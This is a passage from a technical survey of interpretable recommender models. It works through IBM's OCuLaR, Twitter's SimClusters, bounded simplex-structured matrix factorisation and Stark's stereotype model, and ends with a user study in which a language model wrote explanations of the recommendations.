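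### One recommendation worked through

In the 12-by-12 example, the best recommendation for Client 6 is Item 4. The fitted vectors are $p = (0,\, 1.05,\, 1.25)$ for the client and $q = (1.39,\, 0.73,\, 0.82)$ for the item.

| Co-cluster | Client 6 | Item 4 | Product of the two | Probability from this co-cluster alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.39 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
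| 3 | 1.25 | 0.82 | 1.03 | 0.64 |
| All three | | | 1.79 | 0.83 |

The total comes from the unrounded products. Co-clusters 2 and 3 account for the whole recommendation. Item 4 belongs most strongly to co-cluster 1, but that has no effect because Client 6 is outside it.

Unlike the products in the table, the probabilities can't be added, because 0.54 and 0.64 would make 1.18, and a probability can't exceed 1. The correct calculation multiplies the chances of failing, 0.46 × 0.36 = 0.17, and subtracts the result from one to get 0.83. A written explanation can therefore give the fall in probability from 0.83 to 0.64 without co-cluster 2, or to 0.54 without co-cluster 3, but it should not attribute 54 percentage points to one group.

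OCuLaR turns the same numbers into text automatically. It states that it recommends Item 4 to Client 6 "with confidence 0.83" and gives one reason for each co-cluster:

- Client 6 has bought Items 1 to 3, and clients with a similar history, such as Clients 4 and 5, also bought Item 4.
- Client 6 has bought Items 5 to 9, and clients with a similar history, such as Clients 7 to 9, also bought Item 4.

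These sentences follow the calculation closely, with one for each nonzero term. They leave out the relative weight of the two reasons and the number of similar clients who never bought the item. They also depend on someone's choice of cut-off, because the system lists only clients and products with large entries in a co-cluster. The word "confidence" could mislead a salesperson, since 0.83 isn't the chance of closing a sale.

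### Accuracy against readable and unreadable rivals

Heckel and colleagues compared OCuLaR with two unconstrained factorisations and two readable methods that don't use factors:

- *Weighted alternating least squares* (wALS) resembles the confidence-weighted factorisation described earlier, and here gives unknown pairs a weight of 0.01. It can't simply ignore them, because a model that predicted 1 for everything would then be perfect.
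- *Bayesian personalised ranking* (BPR) learns from pairs of items, and tries to score each item a user chose above each item the user did not.
- *User-based* filtering recommends what similar users bought, and can name those users as the reason.
- *Item-based* filtering recommends items similar to those the user already bought, and can name those items.

They also tested a variant of OCuLaR that learns relative preferences, as BPR does. It multiplies each user's terms in the first sum of the objective by the number of items the user hasn't bought divided by the number they have. With a catalogue of 3,000 items, a user with 10 purchases gets a weight of 299 and one with 100 purchases gets 29.

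The tests used three datasets. The first was MovieLens 1M, where ratings of three stars or more counted as positive choices. The second came from CiteULike, a website where 5,551 users had saved scientific articles from a pool of 16,980. The third was IBM's own, with 80,000 client companies and 3,000 products. The researchers trained on three quarters of the choices, tested on the rest and averaged the results over ten splits.

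| Dataset | Measure | OCuLaR | Relative OCuLaR | wALS | BPR | User-based | Item-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | recall@50 | 0.4021 | 0.4086 | 0.3982 | 0.3587 | 0.3757 | 0.3238 |
| MovieLens | MAP@50 | 0.1809 | 0.1805 | 0.1513 | 0.1434 | 0.1639 | 0.1329 |
| CiteULike | recall@50 | 0.3042 | 0.3177 | 0.3331 | 0.0801 | 0.2699 | 0.2921 |
| CiteULike | MAP@50 | 0.0906 | 0.0916 | 0.1003 | 0.0157 | 0.0882 | 0.1287 |
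| IBM | recall@50 | 0.5240 | 0.4780 | 0.5283 | 0.4407 | 0.4995 | 0.4840 |
| IBM | MAP@50 | 0.1801 | 0.1651 | 0.1749 | 0.1325 | 0.1797 | 0.1568 |

On IBM's data, OCuLaR recovers almost as many purchases as wALS and places them slightly higher in the list. On MovieLens it is 1 percent better than wALS on recall and 20 percent better on MAP. Readability comes with lower accuracy on CiteULike, where OCuLaR is 9 percent worse than wALS on recall and 10 percent worse on MAP.

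Item-based filtering has the best MAP on CiteULike, 42 percent higher than OCuLaR's. This contradicts the paper's summary, which ranks the OCuLaR variants first or second on every dataset. A possible reason, which the researchers don't test, is that scientific reading is very specialised. Item-based filtering can learn that readers of one article usually save another particular article, while OCuLaR has to fit both into groups that cover many articles.

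OCuLaR's recall is 4 to 7 percent higher than that of the better of the two neighbour methods on each dataset. This is the fairest measure of its advantage for IBM, which needed a readable method anyway. On IBM's data, user-based filtering nearly matches OCuLaR on MAP (0.1797 against 0.1801).

The comparison with the unconstrained models is less certain. The researchers varied the number of factors for wALS but fixed its other two settings, so better tuning might have improved its results. OCuLaR was not fully tuned either, as a later search over 625 combinations of K and λ on IBM's data found higher recall outside the range used for the table. BPR's recall of 0.08 on CiteULike, less than a third of any other method's, suggests its training went wrong there.

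### How many groups a person can follow

If K, the number of co-clusters, is small, each co-cluster has to cover a large, loosely connected set of clients, and "similar companies" means very little. Raising K makes the co-clusters tighter, but clients and products may belong to more of them. Heckel and colleagues suggest choosing K by looking at the size of the co-clusters and the number each client belongs to, as well as at recall. On MovieLens, they found that 100 to 200 co-clusters gave good predictions without any being very large.

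A salesperson doesn't need to know all 200 co-clusters, because an explanation involves only those that the client and the product share. But if ten co-clusters contributed equally to Client 6's score of 1.79, removing one would lower the probability only from 0.83 to 0.80. The system could print ten accurate sentences, none of which would be a good reason to call the client.

Overlap can also make the groups ambiguous, because it removes the zeros that nonnegative factors need to be unique. In the small example, Item 4 belongs to all three co-clusters. Heckel and colleagues averaged accuracy over ten splits of the data, but they don't report whether the same co-clusters reappeared. A company might be in an "airlines" group in one training run and a more general group in the next.

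### What IBM's salespeople saw

IBM used OCuLaR in an internal tool for its sales teams. In Heckel and colleagues' example, the tool recommends a service called Custom Cloud to a client with 65.4 percent confidence (a dot product of about 1.06). It gives three co-clusters as reasons and lists, for each, the companies that had bought the service and the products they had in common with the client. One co-cluster included several airlines, and another included telecommunications companies. The tool also estimated the price of the deal from what related clients had paid for the same service.

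Nobody had to invent labels for these groups. The model uses no information about industries, but a salesperson who sees a list of airlines will recognise it at once. This is an advantage over a film recommender, where the reader does not know the users in a group and could interpret it only from the films.

Sellers told the researchers that they were pleased to have reasons for the recommendations. One comment was that the tool could help train young salespeople, since the explanations show which kinds of companies buy which products together. These comments are encouraging, but they are the only evidence of how readers responded to the explanations. The paper doesn't report how many sellers used the tool, how often they followed its advice or whether sales rose. No one compared the explanations with simpler ones, such as a list of similar clients from user-based filtering. Most of the researchers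 worked for IBM, so the sellers may have praised the tool out of politeness to colleagues.

### SimClusters: communities from the follow graph

Twitter had far more users and much less time to make each recommendation. *SimClusters* (Satuluri, Wu and colleagues, 2020) represents users, posts and other content by the overlapping communities they belong to. X's help page *Communities Recommendations* describes how the method works and lists the program files for each step.

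The method starts from who follows whom. It treats an account as a producer when others follow it and as a consumer when it follows others, and it builds the communities in three steps.

First, it measures the similarity of two producers as the cosine between their columns in the follow matrix, which equals the number of shared followers divided by the square root of the product of their follower counts. If one account has 100 followers, another has 400 and 40 people follow both, the similarity is 40/√(100 × 400) = 0.2. The method discards similarities below a threshold.

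Second, it divides the producers into communities of similar producers. It uses Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a random search that proposes small changes and keeps those that improve the grouping. It also sometimes keeps a change that doesn't improve the grouping, to avoid getting stuck. Each producer receives a score for at most one community, the one it is "known for". In production this covered the 20 million most-followed accounts and about 145,000 communities, an average of 138 accounts in each.

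Third, it gives each consumer a vector by adding up the scores of the accounts they follow. If $v_a$ is the vector of account a, with at most one nonzero entry, then

$$p_u = \sum_{a \text{ followed by } u} v_a$$

Suppose Ana follows three accounts known for football and one known for jazz, and every score is 1. Her vector over the football, jazz and astronomy communities is (3, 1, 0). The method then removes very small entries as noise, which keeps the vectors sparse.

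Twitter described SimClusters in 2023 as a custom matrix factorisation. Unlike the models above, it finds communities by clustering and calculates a user's entries by addition, instead of searching for the P and Q that best reproduce a table of choices. Each factor is tied to a definite list of accounts, so nobody can rotate or rescale the factors to get an equally good version. Chang and colleagues' distinction between encoders and decoders applies here too. SimClusters has a sparse encoder, so the accounts Ana follows explain why she has a 3 for football.

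Limiting each producer to one community reduces computation, but it often describes people inaccurately. A footballer who also posts about politics is "known for" only one of the two. X therefore computes a second, more detailed vector for each producer by comparing the account's followers with the people interested in each community. When someone follows an account, X uses this vector to recommend posts similar to that account's.

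### Posts as the sum of their likes

A new post starts with an empty vector. Whenever someone likes it, the system adds that person's vector to the post's:

$$q_i = \sum_{u \text{ who liked } i} p_u$$

The vector therefore describes the post's audience, not its words or images. If three people with vectors (4, 0, 0), (5, 1, 2) and (1, 1, 6) like a post, its vector is the sum, (10, 2, 8).

X matches users with the member-run groups on its site, also called Communities, by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. The same calculation for Ana and this post gives

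$$\frac{3 \times 10 + 1 \times 2 + 0 \times 8}{\sqrt{10} \times \sqrt{168}} = \frac{32}{41} = 0.78$$

Football provides 30 of the 32 in the numerator, so a one-line explanation that mentions only football would be nearly complete. If a keen astronomer with the vector (0, 0, 12) then likes the post, the post's vector becomes (10, 2, 20) and Ana's similarity to it falls to 0.45, although neither Ana nor the post's content has changed. An explanation is therefore accurate only for the moment the recommendation was made, and the system would have to store the old vector to explain the recommendation later.

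The numerator can also be explained in terms of other users. Since $q_i$ is a sum of user vectors, $p_u \cdot q_i$ is the sum of $p_u \cdot p_w$ over everyone w who liked the post. So the post scores well for Ana because people who liked it follow the same kinds of accounts as she does. This explanation is faithful to the numerator and doesn't require naming the communities. It resembles the explanation from user-based filtering, but the system doesn't need to compare Ana with every person who liked the post.

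Sparsity also reduced the amount of searching needed to find posts. X's code keeps a list of the top posts for each community, so the system only has to look up the few communities in a user's vector. Twitter reported about 500 million new posts a day, so this reduction probably mattered more to the company than readability.

### Who could read 145,000 communities

Twitter updated the communities every three weeks. The smallest were groups of friends with a few thousand users, and the largest, for news and pop culture, had hundreds of millions. Membership of a small community can be a specific reason for a recommendation, but membership of one of the largest explains little more than that the post is popular.

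Engineers could inspect the communities and the vectors, because a community's best-known accounts serve as its label, much as the airlines did for IBM's salespeople, and a sparse vector is short enough to check by eye. Outsiders could study the method after Twitter published its code in 2023. But Twitter mainly used the communities to find posts, whereas IBM showed OCuLaR's reasons to the salespeople who had to act on them.

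Even for an engineer, the readable part covered only an early stage of the process. Twitter first collected about 1,500 candidate posts from hundreds of millions, partly by using SimClusters. A neural network with about 48 million parameters then scored the candidates using thousands of features, regardless of which method had found each one. SimClusters could show why a post had become a candidate, but not why it appeared at the top of Ana's feed ahead of the other candidates.

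Twitter called SimClusters one of its most useful ways of representing users and posts. On average, half of the feed came from accounts that the user didn't follow. Methods that trace chains of follows and likes supplied about 15 percent of the feed, which leaves at most 35 percent for all methods based on vectors, including SimClusters. These shares indicate how widely Twitter used such methods, but the 2023 description doesn't compare the feed with and without SimClusters, so it is difficult to tell from the outside how much SimClusters improved the recommendations.

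### X's feed in 2026

In September 2025, X still listed SimClusters among the shared models in its published code. The list also included TwHIN, which represents users and posts as dense vectors, so X was already using an unreadable model alongside the readable SimClusters.

X published the code of a new system in January 2026. The first version of its documentation lists two sources of posts, Thunder for recent posts from accounts the user follows and Phoenix for posts from everyone else. An update in May 2026 added sources for advertisements, topics and suggested accounts, and the documentation X (2026) published with it doesn't mention SimClusters. A newsletter by helloai lists SimClusters as part of the old system.

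Phoenix still finds posts by a dot product, the same arithmetic as in matrix factorisation. One neural network turns a user's history into a vector, another turns each post into a vector, and the system retrieves the posts whose vectors have the highest dot product with the user's. But no entry in these vectors stands for a community or anything else that a person could name. A transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, then ranks the retrieved posts.

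SimClusters appears to have no role in the main feed as X documented it in January and May 2026. It may still be used elsewhere. In June 2026, X still described it on a help page as the way to match users with member-run Communities, although that page may be out of date. X released much more code in August. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, and Pensler, in *Auf GitHub*, discuss the ranking and filters in that code but don't establish whether any of SimClusters remains.

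The change isn't evidence that readable factors were less accurate. X says that it removed all hand-made features and most hand-written rules, and that the benefit is simpler data processing and infrastructure. It publishes no comparison between Phoenix and SimClusters.

One part of the new system is easy to read. For each post, the transformer predicts the probability of 15 actions, including liking it, replying and marking it "not interested". The basic score is a weighted sum of those probabilities:

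$$\text{score} = \sum_{a} w_a\, P(\text{action } a)$$

X has published the weights since August and was still changing them in early December, when Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* reported 0.708 for a like and −55.72 for "not interested". If the model predicts a 10 percent chance that Ana will like a post and a 0.1 percent chance that she will mark it "not interested", the two terms are 0.071 and −0.056, so the small risk cancels most of the benefit. Anyone can check this sum, but the published weights don't explain why the transformer predicts that Ana might like the post.

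## User types that rate on the same scale as people

Vu Thanh and colleagues at the University of Mons in Belgium developed bounded simplex-structured matrix factorisation (BSSMF), in which every number is either a star rating or a share. Each latent factor is a user type, an imaginary user with a rating for every item, and each real user is a weighted average of the types, with the shares as weights. By contrast, a strength of 1.05 in one of IBM's co-clusters or an entry of 3 for football in SimClusters has no familiar unit.

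### Why predictions stay between 1 and 5

For ratings from 1 to 5, the constraints are

$$1 \le q_{ik} \le 5, \qquad p_{uk} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{uk} = 1$$

Here $q_{ik}$ is type k's rating of item i, and $p_{uk}$ is type k's share in user u. The predicted rating is the usual dot product. If every type gave an item one star, the weighted average would be 1, and if every type gave it five stars, the average would be 5. All other cases fall in between:

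$$1 = \sum_k p_{uk} \times 1 \;\le\; \sum_k p_{uk}\, q_{ik} \;\le\; \sum_k p_{uk} \times 5 = 5$$

Suppose Ana's shares in three types are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Ana's predicted rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film A | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3.0 + 1.2 + 0.1 = 4.3 |
| Film B | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1.2 + 1.5 + 0.3 = 3.0 |
| Film C | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.4 |

Film A scores well because Ana is mostly like type 1, who loves it. Type 2 likes it too, and type 3's dislike hardly matters because Ana has little in common with that type. Her past ratings affect the score only through her shares. *From latent factors to language*, a user study of this model, points out that telling Ana she will enjoy Film A because she liked a similar film would not reflect the calculation, although it would be easier to understand.

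Both constraints are necessary for this reading. Vu Thanh and colleagues describe an earlier recommender that kept the predictions within the rating scale but left the factors free, so its types could have ratings outside the scale and users could have negative amounts of a type. Another earlier model limited the entries of both matrices but didn't make the shares sum to one. If three shares can each be anything from 0 to 1, a film that all three types rate 5 can score 15.

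BNMF, the Bayesian model described earlier, predicts ratings in the same way. Its expected rating is $1 + 4\, p_u \cdot q_i$, which is a weighted average of the group ratings $1 + 4 q_{ik}$ because the shares in $p_u$ sum to one. Unlike BNMF, BSSMF is trained only by minimising the squared error, and the number of types is the only setting to choose.

### Alternating projected updates

The algorithm improves the types' ratings while holding the users' shares fixed, then does the reverse, and repeats. With $e_{ui} = r_{ui} - p_u \cdot q_i$ for the error on a known rating, the two updates are

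$$q_i \leftarrow \Big[\, q_i + \tfrac{1}{L_Q} \sum_u e_{ui}\, p_u \Big]_{1}^{5}, \qquad p_u \leftarrow \Big[\, p_u + \tfrac{1}{L_P} \sum_i e_{ui}\, q_i \Big]_{\Delta}$$

The expression inside the brackets is an ordinary gradient step. The brackets denote a projection, which replaces the result with the nearest vector that satisfies the constraints. The sums include only known ratings, and $L_Q$ and $L_P$ keep the steps small enough not to overshoot.

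The projection moves item entries outside the rating scale to the nearest end, so 5.3 becomes 5 and 0.8 becomes 1. For shares, it subtracts the same amount from every entry and sets negative results to zero, choosing the amount so that the new entries sum to one. If a step gives (0.9, 0.4, −0.1), subtracting 0.15 and setting the negative result to zero gives (0.75, 0.25, 0). The projection can therefore produce exact zeros without a sparsity penalty.

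The algorithm speeds up training by moving each vector a little further in the direction of its last change before taking the next step. It can also subtract the average rating from the data and the item entries, which permits larger steps without changing the best shares.

*Low-Rank Matrix Factorizations with Volume-based Constraints and Regularizations*, Vu Thanh's doctoral thesis, reports the effect of these choices on MovieLens 1M with five types. Without either improvement, the RMSE on hidden ratings was 0.93. Subtracting the overall average reduced it to 0.89, and the faster algorithm reached 0.87 with or without the subtraction. This 0.06 gap is larger than most gaps between models in the accuracy tests below, so a slow or short training run could easily change which model appears best.

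### Whole digits instead of parts of digits

Plain nonnegative matrix factorisation (NMF) tends to split data into parts, as it did with photographs of faces. Vu Thanh and colleagues compared it with BSSMF on 500 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They treated images as users and pixels as items, with brightness from 0 to 1, and gave both models ten factors.

The NMF factors looked like pieces of digits. Most of the BSSMF factors looked like whole digits, including a recognisable 3, 6 and 7. None looked like an 8, but BSSMF could build one as a weighted average of a 5, a 3 and a slanted 1.

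The constraints explain the difference. Building a digit from separate strokes takes several strokes at nearly full strength, so their weights add up to more than one. BSSMF doesn't allow this, so its factors must already resemble complete digits. When the researchers raised the upper limit on brightness, the factors gradually turned back into parts, because a brighter stroke needs a smaller weight.

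The constraints also made the fit slightly worse. BSSMF's error was 61.56 percent of the size of the data, and NMF's was 59.04 percent.

With film ratings, an NMF factor describes part of a typical user, and its entries can fall below 1 or rise above 5. A BSSMF factor is a complete set of ratings that a person could have given, though there may be no such person and the ratings may not reflect a recognisable taste.

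### Shifting the scale

Relabelling the scale from 1–5 to 0–4 can change an NMF solution, as described earlier, but it does not change the shares in BSSMF, provided that the limits on the item entries move too. For any constant c,

$$\sum_k p_{uk}\,(q_{ik} - c) = \hat r_{ui} - c$$

because the shares sum to one. Subtracting 1 from every type's ratings therefore subtracts 1 from every prediction.

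This helps with a problem in the NMF explanations, where even a one-star rating added to the score. In BSSMF, we can measure each type's rating from the middle of the scale, which is 3. Ana's score for Film A is then 3 + 1.2 + 0.3 − 0.2. The last three terms come from the three types, and type 3's dislike lowers the score. Film C's score is 3 − 1.2 − 0.6 + 0.2.

The starting point from which we measure contributions is still a choice. If we measure from four stars instead, type 2 contributes nothing to Film A's score, because it gives the film that rating. The shares and the predicted rating stay the same, but the list of reasons can change.

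### When only one set of types fits

Each user can be represented as a point with one coordinate for each film. The allowed ratings form a box, and with three types, the types are the corners of a triangle inside it. Every user's predicted ratings lie within the triangle because they are weighted averages of its corners. If the model fits a complete table exactly, and only one triangle inside the box contains all the users, the types are unique apart from their order.

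Without the limits of 1 and 5 on the types' ratings, more than one set of types always gives the same predictions, because we can move the types apart and adjust the users' shares to compensate, as with the groups in BNMF. In BSSMF, the types can move apart only until one of their ratings reaches 1 or 5, and they can move inwards only while the triangle they form still contains every user.

Vu Thanh and colleagues turn this into a theorem using the "sufficiently scattered" condition for nonnegative matrix factorisation (NMF). Subtracting 1 from each type's ratings turns one-star ratings into zeros, and subtracting the ratings from 5 does the same for five-star ratings. Both operations give nonnegative factorisations with the same user shares. The researchers combine the two and apply the NMF result, so ratings at either end of the scale serve as the zeros that a 1-to-5 table lacks.

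The condition holds with K types only if each type gives at least K − 1 films exactly one or five stars and at least K − 1 users have no share in that type. The ratings and the users must also be spread widely enough. With three types, the possible shares form a triangle. The main requirement in *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025) is that the area the users span must contain the largest circle that fits inside this triangle. The condition fails if every user is a fairly even mixture of all three types.

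The 6×6 table mentioned earlier, which has two different nonnegative factorisations, shows what the bounds add. If we divide the table by four, each user's entries in the first version sum to one, and the item entries range from 0 to 3. Making each user's entries in the second version sum to one as well raises its largest item entry to 3.75. A limit of 3 on item entries therefore excludes the second version, and Vu Thanh and colleagues prove that the first is then the only possible factorisation.

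The condition is sufficient for a unique solution but not necessary. In simulations with 100 users, 100 items and ten types, BSSMF came closer to the true types than NMF, both when none of the types' ratings were at the ends of the scale and when 30 percent were. BSSMF sometimes recovered the types almost perfectly even when the condition failed.

An engineer can also check the condition for many models of moderate size. In *Checking the Sufficiently Scattered Condition using a Global Non-Convex Optimization Software*, Gillis and Luce (2024) checked it exactly for up to a few dozen factors and tables with up to a few thousand rows or columns.

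### Missing ratings

Like the uniqueness results for NMF, the theorem assumes a complete table. Vu Thanh and colleagues acknowledge that it does not hold when ratings are missing, as they usually are in a recommender.

The invented table from the start shows how this can go wrong. Ana, Ben and Cleo rated Films 1 and 2 (4, 2), (2, 4) and (2, 2). Two types can't fit these ratings, because averages of two types would lie on a straight line and these three points don't. Three types fit all thirteen known ratings exactly, but in more than one way. In both versions below, Ana belongs entirely to type 1, Ben to type 2 and Cleo to type 3, while Dan is a mixture.

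| | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 3 | Film 4 | Dan's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version, type 1 | 4 | 2 | 1.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| First version, type 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0.25 |
| First version, type 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Second version, type 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Second version, type 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Second version, type 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The first version predicts 4 for Ben's missing rating of Film 4, and the second predicts 3. Dan is a quarter like Cleo in one version and not at all like her in the other. At most one version could fit the table if it had no gaps.

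Three types are a lot for four users. Thousands of ratings per type would leave much less freedom, though how much less is unknown. Even for nonnegative factorisation, the theory of tables with missing entries is at an early stage. *Geometry of low nonnegative rank matrix completion* (2026) notes that earlier work focused on algorithms, and its first main result concerns tables that a single factor can complete.

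A practical test would be to train BSSMF several times on the same ratings and compare the types. Vu Thanh and colleagues used ten random starts for their MovieLens experiments, but they report only how much the accuracy varied.

### Accuracy on MovieLens

The MovieLens tests simulated new users. For the 1M dataset, the researchers set aside 500 of the 6,040 users and learned the types from the rest. Keeping the types fixed, they then calculated each new user's shares from 80 percent of that user's ratings and predicted the other 20 percent. For the 100K dataset, they set aside 50 users. The table gives the average RMSE.

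| Factors (K) | BSSMF, 1M | NMF, 1M | Unconstrained, 1M | BSSMF, 100K | NMF, 100K | Unconstrained, 100K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| 50 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 1.01 | 1.13 |

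With one factor, BSSMF does worst because every user has a share of 1 in the only type, so everyone gets the same prediction for a film. The other two models can multiply a film's entry by a larger number for generous raters. NMF's error of 0.88 on the 1M dataset is puzzling because, when all ratings are positive, making a single factor's entries positive never increases the error, so NMF and the unconstrained model should fit equally well. The paper's text also gives 0.91 as the error of a one-factor model.

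BSSMF has the clearest advantage with many factors. On the 1M dataset, its error rises only from 0.86 with 10 types to 0.89 with 100, and stays there with 200. The unconstrained model's error rises to 0.99, a sign that it is fitting noise. The bounds prevent BSSMF from using extreme values to match a few unusual ratings.

However, the unconstrained model had no penalty on large values and no bias terms. Limiting its predictions to the range 1 to 5 would also have helped, since that can never increase an error, but the paper doesn't mention doing this. The results at 100 factors therefore show that BSSMF needs less tuning, not that it would beat a well-tuned unconstrained model.

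The models' errors are almost the same when each uses its best number of factors. On the 1M dataset, the lowest error is 0.86 for BSSMF and 0.87 for the unconstrained model. On the 100K dataset, all three models reach 0.89 with five factors. The results for five types matter most for readability, and on the 1M dataset, using five instead of ten raises the error by only about 0.01 stars.

### Stark's stereotypes

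An earlier model also describes each user with shares that sum to one. Stark (2018), in *Expressive recommender systems through normalized nonnegative models*, a paper that first appeared in 2015, calls the types "stereotypes". In the general version, each stereotype has a probability of giving each item one star, two stars and so on, and these probabilities sum to one. If $q_{iz}$ lists the stereotypes' probabilities of giving item i exactly z stars, then

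$$P(r_{ui} = z) = p_u \cdot q_{iz}$$

In this version, the step from one star to two need not mean the same as the step from three to four. It can also handle answers with no natural order. But it has many more numbers to learn, so Stark's experiments use a simpler version with only "like" and "dislike", which treats a rating divided by five as the probability of liking the film, so four stars means 0.8. This simpler version is close to BSSMF with limits of 0 and 5, and Stark also trains it by alternating between users and items.

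A natural measure of the distance between two users is half the sum of the absolute differences between their shares, which is 0.4 for (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). Stark interprets this distance through a guessing game. A referee picks one of the two users at random and reveals that user's rating of a film, and the player guesses which user gave it. Even with the most revealing film possible, the best guess is right with probability (1 + 0.4)/2, or 70 percent.

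Stark describes each stereotype by averaging its probability of liking a film over all films in each genre. In a model with two stereotypes on MovieLens 1M, one liked most films regardless of genre. The other was more sceptical, but liked documentaries and film noir and disliked horror. Adding a third stereotype left these two almost unchanged. The new one liked action, adventure, fantasy and children's films and disliked documentaries and horror. The first stereotype seems to describe a generous rater more than a taste in films, as might be expected in a model without user biases.

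The same averages can arrange genres in a hierarchy. Let $t_g$ be the vector of the stereotypes' average probabilities of liking genre g. Stark places genre g under genre h if

$$t_g \cdot t_h \;\ge\; (1 - \varepsilon) \sum_k t_{gk}$$

for a small tolerance ε. In words, the stereotypes that like g must also tend to like h. Suppose two stereotypes like westerns with probabilities 0.8 and 0.1, and dramas with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8. The dot product is 0.80. The westerns' probabilities sum to 0.9, and 0.80/0.9 is 0.89, so with ε = 1/3 westerns go under dramas. The dramas' probabilities sum to 1.7, and 0.80/1.7 is only 0.47, so dramas don't go under westerns.

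The resulting hierarchy reflects audiences rather than subjects, and popularity strongly affects it. When ε = 1/3, if every stereotype likes a genre with probability at least two thirds, every other genre automatically goes under it. Stark had to leave film noir and war films out of the published diagram because most users rated them highly and they were connected to all the other genres.

Stark tested accuracy with three stereotypes on MovieLens 100K and eight on 1M, training on 80 percent of the ratings. The strongest competitor was SVD++, an unconstrained factorisation that includes biases and uses the list of items each person has rated.

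| Model | MAE, 100K | RMSE, 100K | MAE, 1M | RMSE, 1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stark's model | 0.699 | 0.984 | 0.643 | 0.920 |
| SVD++ | 0.719 | 0.912 | 0.668 | 0.851 |
| Item-based filtering | 0.723 | 0.924 | 0.688 | 0.876 |
| User-based filtering | 0.737 | 0.944 | 0.703 | 0.905 |
| NMF | 0.747 | 0.949 | 0.727 | 0.920 |

Stark concludes that readability did not reduce predictive power, which is true only for the MAE. The model's MAE is 3 to 4 percent lower than that of SVD++, but its RMSE is 8 percent higher. It must therefore make more large errors, even though its typical error is smaller. Stark prefers the MAE because some low ratings have nothing to do with taste in films, so even an excellent model will sometimes be completely wrong. That is reasonable, but SVD++ had to predict the same kind of ratings and made fewer large errors. Rounding predictions to whole stars could produce this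 pattern, because it makes many errors exactly zero and others larger, but the paper doesn't mention rounding.

Stark's second paper tests short lists of recommendations, a test Vu Thanh and colleagues did not run for BSSMF. Stark hid some five-star ratings from MovieLens 1M, mixed each hidden film with 1,000 films the user had not rated, and checked whether the model ranked it near the top. The model did about as well as PureSVD, an established unconstrained method, and did particularly well on short lists.

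For this test, Stark trained the model as if every missing rating were a zero. That suits the task, because people have often chosen not to watch the films they haven't rated. But a little-known film then gets a low value even if everyone who saw it gave it five stars, so a reader can no longer take a stereotype's value for a film as the rating that stereotype would give.

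## A study of 326 people reading explanations from a readable model

An engineer can follow BSSMF's calculation, but most people who receive its recommendations will never see a table of user types and shares, so they need the numbers explained in sentences. In *From latent factors to language*, Manderlier, Lecron, Vu Thanh and Gillis (2025) had a large language model write those sentences, then asked students and staff at their university what they thought of them. Three of the four researchers had developed BSSMF.

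### Ten ratings and three recommendations

The researchers picked 100 films from a large MovieLens dataset, favouring popular and recent ones and taking only one from each series. Each of 440 participants rated ten of them at random. The researchers added these 4,400 ratings to about 3.9 million from MovieLens users, so the types mostly describe those users. The participants' ratings were mainly used to work out their shares.

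Manderlier and colleagues trained models with 3, 5 and 10 types. The RMSE on the training ratings fell from 0.72 to 0.68 and then 0.61, but on hidden ratings it rose from 0.83 to 0.85 and then 0.89. On MovieLens 1M, however, BSSMF had done best with ten types. A likely reason is that users in the new dataset had rated an average of only about 29 films, against more than 160 in MovieLens 1M. The model has to estimate nine free shares from a participant's ten ratings if it uses ten types, but only four if it uses five.

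The researchers chose five types as a compromise between accuracy and interpretability. Three would have been slightly more accurate and quicker to learn, so five is justified only if it separates tastes that three would merge, which they did not test. The hidden ratings came only from users with more than ten ratings. This excludes every participant, so the prediction error for the people in the study is unknown.

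To avoid recommending the same few films to everyone, the system collected up to 20 films with a predicted rating of at least 4 and drew three at random, with chances proportional to the predictions. A film predicted at 5 was only 1.25 times as likely to be drawn as one predicted at 4. The draw raised the number of different films recommended from 56 to 95. A complete explanation of why a film was recommended would have to include the random draw, but the language model's instructions didn't mention it.

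Of the 440 participants, 326 came back to judge three recommendations each. The researchers had divided them into four groups. One group saw only the film and a synopsis, and the other three also saw an explanation based on the user types, on films the person had liked, or on both.

### Five names for five columns of ratings

The language model, a version of DeepSeek R1 that the researchers preferred to six others, first had to describe the types. For each type it received the titles and genres of all 100 films, ranked by the type's rating. It produced these descriptions:

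- *The Epic Enthusiast* likes intense, dramatic films such as *Saving Private Ryan* and *Braveheart*, and some lighter ones such as *Zootopia*.
- *The Thought Provoker* likes dark, psychological films such as *Parasite* and *Fight Club*.
- *The Nostalgic Visionary* likes timeless stories and striking images, as in *Aladdin* and *Twelve Monkeys*.
- *The Thrill Seeker* likes high-energy films, from *Terminator* to *Gone Girl*.
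- *The Dark Explorer* likes unconventional, boundary-pushing films such as *Joker* and *Pulp Fiction*.

The ratings are part of the recommender, but the names are an interpretation and could be wrong. For example, it is hard to see why *Fight Club* belongs with the Thought Provoker rather than the Dark Explorer. The researchers had told the language model that if two descriptions were too similar, it was not distinguishing the types enough. If two types really had similar tastes, the language model would have had to exaggerate the difference.

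A description based on highly rated films can also miss what sets a type apart. Among 100 popular films, several types may give *Forrest Gump* more than four stars, so the film would help to describe each of them without distinguishing between them. One type might stand for generous raters, as one of Stark's stereotypes seemed to, but a language model asked to describe its taste in films would probably still describe a particular taste. Manderlier and colleagues print the descriptions without the ratings they were based on, and they didn't ask people whether the descriptions matched the ratings.

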